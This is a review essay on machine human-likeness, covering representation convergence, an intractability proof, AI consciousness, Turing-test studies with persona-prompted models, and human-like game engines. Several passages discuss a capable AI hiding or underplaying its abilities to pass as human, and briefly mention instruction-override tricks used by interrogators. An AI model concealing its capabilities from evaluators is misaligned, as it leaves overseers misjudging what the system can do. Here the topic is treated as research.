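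To measure agreement, researchers can give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten others each model places nearest. If the two lists have three items in common, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues report a best score of around 0.16 between vision and language models, which is well above chance but far from 1. They leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

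Later work has made the hypothesis look weaker. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models tend to be more alike only by this nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, argues, as described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow.

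*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If every cow in a model's training pictures stands on grass, a state that occurs whenever the model sees a cow might represent either cows or cows on grass. Correlations in the data fit both equally well. Two models could therefore score as similar while representing different things, and the difference would appear only in pictures of cows somewhere without grass, such as a beach.

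*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of meaning align across different kinds of model but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge on events in the world or their probabilities, because these are not themselves representations.

People also select the data, since they take the photographs and write the captions, usually about things that interest them. The models may therefore be converging on the world as people record it, and a machine trained on data from radio telescopes or bacterial chemistry might not converge with them.

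Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only a limited kind of human-likeness. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends it to brains, which should share the common representation if they too reflect the structure of the world. But brains would share it only to the extent that they represent the world accurately. An improving model might become more like us until it matched our accuracy, then less like us as it corrected our mistakes. A shared representation also would not determine how a machine reasons or what it wants, just as two drivers with the same map can take different routes.

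### A proof that human-like minds are out of reach

Some researchers doubt that learning from human data can produce a human-like mind at all. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that doing so is computationally intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, the computation required grows too fast for any realistic amount of computing power.

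Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost. She can also draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a source D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist, and Dr. Ingenia has to find one.

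She doesn't need a close match. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. Her program A must be of limited length and must satisfy

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where |B| is the number of behaviours in B and n measures the complexity of the situations. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, a random choice would be suitable 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε(n). This margin can shrink as n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With a margin of 1/n² and n = 1,000, a success rate of 1.0001 per cent would be enough. Her method doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

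The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which. Someone with Dr. Ingenia's method could proceed as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and give the pairs to the method.
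2. Test the program it returns on new pairs.
3. If the program beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists. If repeated attempts fail, none does.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. If they are right, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys", however human they seem.

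Guerzhoy replies that although the task is described as learning from a source D of human behaviour, in the proof D can be any source that a computer could simulate efficiently, including one that scrambles its outputs like a secret code. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which alone rules out most conceivable sources.

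He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for ImageNet photographs" leaves every step as valid as before, yet programs have learned to label those photographs. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is an easy task, so something must be wrong with the argument.

Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow complicated procedures, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a code. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and the written steps would make the behaviour easier to learn. People may also carry out only procedures that are already known, and the training data could include examples of these. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that learning human behaviour is infeasible,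 not that he has shown it is feasible.

His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Children also learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. They do it because they start with biases suited to the task, not by solving Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof gives no reason why a machine could not have such biases too.

The theorem describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so current chatbots' success at a particular level of complexity doesn't directly refute it. For the same reason, the theorem alone can't rule out any particular level of human-likeness.

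Even a repaired proof would leave two possibilities open. Engineers making a brain emulation would copy the brain's structure, so they wouldn't have to infer a mind from samples of behaviour. And building a superintelligence that was nothing like a person would not require solving Dr. Ingenia's problem.

### Whether consciousness follows level or likeness

A machine could match or exceed human abilities and still lack conscious experience. Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might have no use for consciousness. In people, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need slow, focused attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on unconscious processing. A superintelligence would be an expert in every field, so perhaps nothing would be new to it. If it could redesign itself, it might remove consciousness to save resources.

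Schwitzgebel's *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016) raises two objections. First, new problems never run out, because mathematical problems can be arbitrarily difficult and a superintelligence with rivals would have to outthink other superintelligences. Second, a complex system has to share information widely among its parts to act coherently, and several leading theories link consciousness to such sharing. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised parts of a mind at once. If an AI noticed bright light from one direction, reported it to others and adjusted its hearing and plans accordingly, such theories would suggest that it consciously saw the light.

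Schneider (2017), in *Guest post by Susan Schneider*, argues that a machine might handle new problems and coordinate its parts in ways that human brains don't. An octopus's arms can act without direction from its brain. Schneider thinks there are plausibly two conscious subjects in the body of a patient whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected. The halves coordinate so well, by watching what the other does, that even the patient's spouse doesn't notice. A machine with a global workspace might still be unconscious if experience also depends on properties of neurons that engineers have no reason to reproduce.

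She accepts that a machine that copied the exact causal workings of a brain could be conscious, but she doubts that anyone will build one for ordinary purposes. She compares the project to making a gold sphere the size of Venus, which is possible in principle but nobody has a reason to do.

Schwitzgebel and Schneider disagree partly about whether consciousness depends more on a system's intelligence or on its resemblance to a brain. If Schwitzgebel's objections are right, the abilities that make a system highly intelligent also make it likely to be conscious. Schneider thinks resemblance to a brain matters more. iai News' *Big tech doesn’t want AI to become conscious*, an interview with Schneider, presents her view that AI could be far more intelligent than people without ever being conscious. Neither position has strong evidence, because researchers have studied consciousness only in people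 and other animals, where intelligence, brains and experience occur together.

If moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to feel, then this dispute affects whether a machine could have moral standing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we may care about intelligence partly because it accompanies sentience in the creatures we know. The two might not occur together in an unfamiliar mind. A machine without sentience could then be a better scientist than anyone alive and have no more moral claim on us than a calculator. But if reasoning matters morally in its own right, a machine could deserve moral consideration however strange its mind is.

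Human-like behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the kind of mind behind it. Schwitzgebel notes that an AI might talk like a person while its processing is spread over many servers, splits and merges, or has no single centre. There might then be no fact about how many subjects it contains, which would be a problem for rights such as one vote per person, because they assume that we can count people.

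He also thinks that the first conscious AI might have a sophisticated mind rather than a simple, animal-like one, an idea he calls the Leapfrog Hypothesis. Engineers already have systems that can discuss *Hamlet*. Once they find whatever produces experience, they could add it to such a system, and the first conscious AI would already be capable of sophisticated thought. In a 2024 survey that he cites, 25 per cent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70 per cent by 2100.

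If such machines are conscious, shutting them down or deceiving them in tests could violate their rights, although researchers recommend these measures to keep superintelligent AI under control. If they aren't conscious but people believe they are, people might sacrifice real human interests for them. Schwitzgebel recommends building only machines that no viable theory counts as meaningfully conscious, or that every viable theory counts as conscious and deserving of rights. A superintelligence that behaved like a person but worked quite differently inside would probably belong to neither group.

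## Experiments in which machines try to pass as people

Researchers have no superintelligence to experiment on, but they can test how well today's language models pass as people. These models can already recall more facts than any one person, so the tests also give some idea of how easily a machine can hide an advantage.

### A game with two witnesses

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the best-known of these experiments. (An early version appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, on a split screen. One witness was a person, the other was a machine, and both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. This is harder for the machine than a conversation with one witness,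 because the interrogator can compare the two and knows that exactly one is human. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

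The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played with and without instructions to adopt a persona. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
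|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A machine passed if interrogators chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. This criterion is lenient, because careless interrogators would also choose the machine about half the time. The researchers included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually recognised it, so they were not just guessing. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person, which is more than the criterion required. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, especially among the undergraduates.

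Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The extra time nearly tripled the number of messages but did not help the interrogators.

The rate of 73 per cent shows a detectable difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict on the model would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this, but reply that people differ from one another too, and that one of any two human witnesses might regularly seem more human than the other. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. GPT-4.5 had instructions that helped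 it fit that idea, while the human witnesses acted as themselves.

### What the persona changed

Even when they left out the persona, the researchers told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave the models the human players' instructions, recent news and some facts that the participants would share. The persona was a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the most successful, so the results show how the models perform with a good prompt.

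This persona raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36 to 73 per cent. It changed how the model wrote and presented itself but did not make it more intelligent. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that displaying knowledge contributed little. He adds that they can appear human-like but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

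A test in Finland suggests that a newer model can work out how to seem human. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a language model and asked it to write the prompt, which they gave to ChatGPT 5.2, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human player's. The prompt describes an ordinary Finn of 18 to 35, typing quickly on a phone, who forgets details, dodges some questions and is sometimes inconsistent. The model's method for seeming human included hiding its abilities, since the prompt states that the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful".

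Thirty-six people completed the Finnish test in May 2026. Each judge wrote questions that went to both another participant and the model, and saw the two answers side by side. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had predicted the model would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish.

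There were so few judges that, among those willing to decide, the data fit any true success rate between about 35 and 68 per cent. Finns may therefore be somewhat better than chance at this, but they evidently don't find it easy.

### Speed, knowledge and polish

A superhuman machine might reveal itself by answering too fast, knowing too much or writing too well. The researchers largely removed speed as a clue in these experiments. Jones and Bergen delayed each machine's messages according to their length, and the Finnish judges received both answers at the same moment.

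Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the American five-minute games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. But interrogators who based their verdict on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One of them judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model that answered every question correctly would not have convinced that interrogator it was human.

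The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific participants, and they also identified the machine more often. They did better with almost every kind of question, though, so their success doesn't show that testing a witness's ability works. Their advantage may have come from sharing a campus with the human witness, which let them ask about local slang or places to have lunch.

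The most common reasons interrogators gave, in 27 per cent of games, concerned the witness's use of language, and a typing error could count as evidence of a human. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative such clues are. People and models read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding and answered questions about them. Then 3,824 people each saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to pick out either the human answer or the artificial one.

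GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and contained fewer typing errors. The judges relied heavily on length, which helped them tell the two apart. They did worse with GPT-5, whose answers were closer to human length. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, a standard measure on which a score of 0 is no better than guessing. In a choice between two answers, a score of 1 means being right roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the time, and 2 means roughly 85 to 90 per cent.

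| Judges | Machine | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The negative score means that GPT-4 usually picked the wrong answer as the human one, because it treated longer answers as human. GPT-5 used the evidence much better than people did. It associated dense punctuation and repetition with AI, and typing errors with people. A simple statistical model using only such features separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4's. GPT-5's answers were therefore still easy to distinguish from human ones in principle, though most people could hardly do it.

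Speech gives judges more evidence than text does. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test with spoken dialogues in which people were right about 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45 per cent as judges, and the best reached 63 per cent, so GPT-5's advantage in judging written answers doesn't extend to every AI judge or every medium.

### What judges expect of a machine

Judges can do worse than chance if they have the wrong idea of what machines are like. In the Finnish test, 16 of the judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 rounds. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, and picked an answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb as the human's, over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

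According to Segersven and Henttonen, language has consistently been the best clue in games where a human outsider poses as a member of some group, because outsiders get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 did not make such mistakes, and the judges had not expected a machine to manage everyday Finnish. The judges did better when they looked for known strengths and weaknesses of language models, and slightly better than chance when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Segersven had found a similar weakness in an earlier test among rock climbers, where the model was fluent in climbing slang but unconvincing about fear.

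A few interrogators also took ELIZA for a person because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they thought an AI would not be. The most accurate interrogators in the American test typed nonsense or used known tricks for overriding a model's instructions, but few people tried either. It is unclear whether these methods made them more accurate or whether the people who think of them are better interrogators anyway.

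Expectations change as people get used to machines, so a model that passes one year could fail the next. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but no better at picking out the human ones. Jones and Bergen found no reliable benefit from using chatbots often or knowing more about them.

### Whether training for human-likeness costs ability

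A persona prompt does not change the model, so GPT-4.5 could play a slangy teenager for one person and then solve equations for another. Training alters the model itself, and might make it more human-like while weakening its other abilities.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, turned the impression of humanity into a number that they could train models to increase. They took 557 of the longer games from the American test and had GPT-5 guess which witness was human and explain why. GPT-5 was right in 65 per cent of these games, compared with 55 per cent for the human interrogators. The researchers condensed its 2,735 reasons into a list of 16 traits and scored a conversation with the formula

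score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

- a₁ to a₁₆ are ratings from 1 to 5 of how far the conversation shows each trait.
- w₁ to w₁₆ are weights, chosen so that the score separates people from machines as well as possible.
- b is a constant.

Brief and casual replies have the largest weight, 1.37. Small typing errors have a weight of 0.71 and lower-case texting 0.47. Admitting ignorance helps a witness slightly, with a weight of 0.12. Most of the traits concern style, so a model could raise its score a lot without thinking any differently.

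The researchers then trained seven open models to prefer higher-scoring conversations in which they played medical patients. In a test of one of them, 69 people acted as doctors, chatted with two artificial patients at a time and said which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model, won 61.8 per cent of its comparisons. The original version won 53.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, won 34.3 per cent.

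Hasan and colleagues write that the training did not affect the models' overall performance, but they tested only emotional intelligence. On one test, a small LLaMa model's score rose from 33.7 to 46.8, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 54.7 to 52.3. The larger models hardly changed. Training a model to write short, casual replies seems more likely to hurt its ability to write long proofs or careful explanations, which they didn't test.

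The gain in human-likeness was also narrow. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) used the same trained model as the voice of a talking avatar. Fifty-nine clinicians and students spoke with two artificial patients, one run by the trained model and one by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini seemed more human-like to 54 per cent of them and the trained model to 22 per cent, while the rest noticed no difference. One likely reason is that the trained model had learned to seem human in text messages, and much of what it learned, such as making typing errors and leaving out capital letters, can't be heard in speech.

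In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as if they had feelings, intentions and a sense of self. The trained models did not pose as people, and still said they were AIs when asked. But the researchers measured a wider range of abilities, including reasoning, planning, reading and following instructions.

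Since almost any extra training of this kind made the models somewhat worse, the researchers compared each one with a twin that they had trained in the opposite direction, to sound more like a machine. They repeated this five times for every model. Most differences were small:

- Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, scored about 1.7 percentage points lower than its twin at following instructions and 1.5 points lower on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The larger models showed no clear difference on either.
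- All five models did worse on a test of resisting common misconceptions, by 0.5 to 1.9 points.
- All five were also more likely to fall back on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. The largest drop was 3.6 points.
- All five were slightly better at giving the right answer in a test where users often suggested a wrong one.

This comparison isolates the effect of the training's direction, but it can't show how much ability the human-like models lost relative to the originals, because both twins may have lost some. The direction made little difference to reasoning, and the human-like models scored lower mainly on truthfulness. The researchers suggest that filling gaps with imagination is itself a human-like habit, in which case the lower scores may reflect part of what the models learned.

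These experiments provide no evidence that a model must lose much of its ability in order to seem more human, but they used small models and light training.

### Passing as someone less able

A superintelligence trying to pass as a person would be imitating someone far less capable. This may get harder as the gap in ability grows, but skill at imitation may grow too. Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models imitate one another, and the scores ranked the models in much the same order as standard tests of ability. The sample is small, and the ranking doesn't show that a strong model can imitate every weaker one, but it suggests that models that are better at this game tend to be more capable in general.

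Ability alone is not enough for an imitator to pass. The same researchers illustrate this with an imaginary agent that asks every witness for a password known only to its own copies. An imitator that has had no chance to learn the password will fail, however intelligent it is. A question about where students eat lunch works similarly.

The persona experiments required only vague ignorance. The models could answer that they didn't know something or had forgotten it, and few interrogators pressed them. Posing as someone with particular gaps in their knowledge is harder. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, so that she gets 52 − 27 = 35 rather than 25, but still gets 68 − 25 = 43 right. Her teacher would soon notice if a model playing her made random mistakes instead. The model has to work out what her faulty method would produce for each problem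 and give that answer, even though it can also produce the correct one. Five minutes of small talk would not show an interrogator whether it can do this.

### What people call human-like

People don't always contrast being human-like with being better than human. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. The researchers gave examples of technologies that people call human-like but deliberately did not define the term.

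Some participants used "human-like" to mean closely matching people, flaws included. A content manager said that ChatGPT's comma errors almost made it more human, because people often make the same ones. An engineer described the text a model had written for his flyers as "much more creative than I am". He also thought the Go program AlphaGo had been human-like when it defied expectations, though it became famous for beating the best human players. Others applied the word to conversation that flows naturally, apologies for mistakes, or tasks that used to need a person.

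In this usage, a machine can become more human-like by making a common mistake or by outdoing the person who describes it. The engineer probably meant that creativity is a human kind of achievement at any level. This may be another reason why descriptions like IBM's combine the two. Guided discussions with thirty people can't show how common the usage is, and they took place when chatbots were still a novelty.

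### What a pass says about level of intelligence

ELIZA and GPT-4o had similarly low success rates in the American test, at 23 and 21 per cent, although GPT-4o can write programs and translate between dozens of languages, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. GPT-4.5's rate doubled when the researchers gave it a character to play, though its abilities were the same. Success in the game is therefore not a reliable measure of a machine's ability.

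Passing still takes some ability. Jones and Bergen point out that superficial tricks can't fully explain a pass, because a successful machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. It must follow the conversation, remember what it has said and respond sensibly to questions nobody could have prepared it for. Passing is therefore good evidence that the machine can do at least what it did in the game, which was chatting in most cases.

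Interrogators could learn more by setting harder tasks, as long as people can do them. If they ask both witnesses to follow a complicated story or plan a journey with several constraints, a machine must do so about as well as people do to pass. If they set tasks that no person can do, a machine that passes either couldn't do them or held back, and interrogators can't tell which from its answers.

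## Playing strength and human-likeness in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Games let researchers measure how well a machine plays and how human its play seems on the same positions. A conversation can show how human a machine seems, but little about its ability. Computers have played chess and Go far better than any person for years, so researchers can compare superhuman play with human play directly.

### How researchers measure strength and likeness

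Ratings measure strength. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it rises more if the beaten opponent was stronger. In the Elo system, the best-known one, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent, 200 points to 76 per cent and 500 points to 95 per cent. Only differences matter, so ratings from separate groups of players are not directly comparable.

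Move-matching accuracy, a measure of outward human-likeness, is how often a system chooses the same move as the person did in positions from real games. No system can reach 100 per cent, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60 per cent of players choose one move and 40 per cent another, the best possible score is 60 per cent, which a system gets by always playing the more popular move. Two players chosen at random would match each other only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that a system predicts people well, but not that its choices vary as theirs do.

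### Human-trained and self-taught Go programs

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two neural networks with the same structure. One learned to predict moves from records of games between human amateurs. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days.

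| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with professionals' moves | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Lower | About 500 Elo points higher |

The self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the figure of 500 points and explains that the self-taught network matched fewer of the professionals' moves because it predicts the best move, while the professionals often played weaker ones. The self-taught network was still better at judging which professional would win.

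More strength did not always mean less likeness. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, matched professionals 51.3 per cent of the time, more often than the smaller one. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. (Size and training time both changed, so it is unclear which of them raised the accuracy.)

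AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play before moving on to new variations. But it mastered ladders only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn this simple pattern for capturing stones early on.

Systems that learn from human games can also reach superhuman strength. AlphaGo Master, which used human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. It then lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Results like this were behind Silver and Sutton's later argument for learning from experience.

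### Why a weakened engine is not a human-like one

Chess websites have long offered weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine, or chess-playing program, can search. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes an engine's moves more human in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They let Stockfish look between 1 and 15 single moves ahead. They also used versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training. Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess.

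The researchers then trained a similar network, Maia, on human games. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The table gives some of the systems' best results and the ratings of the players they matched best.

| System | Best accuracy | Players matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
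| Maia, trained on players rated about 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. Limiting its search made it lose more games, but its mistakes were not the ones weak players make. The strongest version was generally the best of them at predicting even weak players' moves. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from, and Maia was also the best at predicting serious mistakes.

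Simply reducing a superhuman machine's ability is therefore unlikely to give it the human-like mistakes it would need in Turing's game.

Looking ahead seemed to make play less human. When the researchers added a short search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the loss came from the search settings. They also wanted search because strong players plan ahead, which a network that only picks the most natural move does not do. The weakest Maia played better than the people it imitated, because averaging removed their individual mistakes, but the strongest was rated hundreds of points below the players it imitated.

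Their search explores possible continuations and favours moves that look promising or to which the human-trained network assigns a high probability. One setting controls how much those probabilities affect the search. The table shows the resulting accuracy in chess and Go.

| Players predicted | No search | Network's weight 5 | Weight 2 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
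| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search improved predictions of people's moves, especially those of stronger players. When the search gave too little weight to the network's output, accuracy fell below the level without search. Most search settings also made the programs stronger. With some settings, a program won more than 90 per cent of its games against the same network without search and also predicted people's moves better. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

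For games in which players move simultaneously, they wrote the compromise as an explicit penalty. The program tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × D(π, τ), where D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) × log( π(a) / τ(a) ), summed over every action a.

- π(a) is the probability that the program takes action a.
- τ(a) is the probability that the human-trained network gives to the same action.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it becomes large if the program often does things that people rarely do.
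- λ is the weight of the penalty.

If each action has a fixed value, the best compromise is to take it with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(value of a / λ). Suppose people choose a move worth 0.5 in 80 per cent of cases and a better one, worth 0.6, in the other 20 per cent. The program then chooses as follows:

| λ | Probability of the better move |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 20% |
| 1 | 22% |
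| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The program imitates people when λ is large and plays to win when λ is small. At values in between, it departs from human habits mostly where it gains a lot. The penalty is largest for moves that people almost never consider. At λ = 0.1, a move that people play 10,000 times less often than the usual one has to be worth 0.92 more before the program plays both equally often. If rewards run from 0 to 1, hardly any move is that much better, so the program would miss most of the excellent moves that people wouldn't expect.

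### Diplomacy, where partners matter

In chess, a perfect strategy works against any opponent, but in Diplomacy, how good a move is depends on what the other players do. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player who supports a neighbour's attack wastes the order if the neighbour doesn't attack. Jacob and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local drivers' convention even if a different one would work among self-driving cars.

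They tested the version of Diplomacy in which players can't exchange messages. A network that imitated human players predicted their orders well but played weakly. Search without a penalty scored much better and predicted people much worse. The penalty allowed better combinations:

- With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of the imitator.
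- With λ = 0.001, it did better than search without a penalty on both measures, by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy.

Two earlier programs that had learned by reinforcement, without such a penalty, predicted only 29.1 and 37.8 per cent of human orders.

The researchers also filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs, some of which had learned from human games. An equal share of the points was 14.3 per cent. The program with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent, a similar program without the penalty 31.3 per cent, and the imitator 7.9 per cent. The lead of 1.6 percentage points is small given that each average has a standard error of 0.7. But staying a little closer to human play didn't weaken the program, and it may have helped. A test with human partners would be better evidence, because the benefit is supposed to come from fitting in with people.

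### The newest human-like chess systems

Predictions of human chess moves have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| System | Accuracy | Looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | No |
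| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | No |

The researchers used the same network design for Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points and won several tournaments in which Stockfish also played. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. That is true of the design, but the two networks were trained separately, Maia-3 on human games and Leela's on games Leela had played against itself, and neither has both qualities.

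A system can predict some human moves with hardly any understanding of chess. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used simple statistical models of move sequences, one for each of seven skill groups, that do not calculate which move is best. Their accuracy dropped around each side's 25th move, by which time most games have left commonly played sequences.

The best players' moves are harder to predict without calculation. In *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network trained on human games adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. This raised the accuracy of move predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent for players rated above 3000 in fast games.

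To find out how much of the gain came from Stockfish, Carlson trained two otherwise identical versions, one with its evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

Some of these "human" moves may have come from machines. Before Carlson cleaned the data, between 76 and 98 per cent of the positions from players rated above 3000 came from accounts that belonged to declared chess programs or had broken the site's rules. Only 105 people remained in that group in the final test. If some of them secretly used an engine, Stockfish's evaluations would help to predict their moves.

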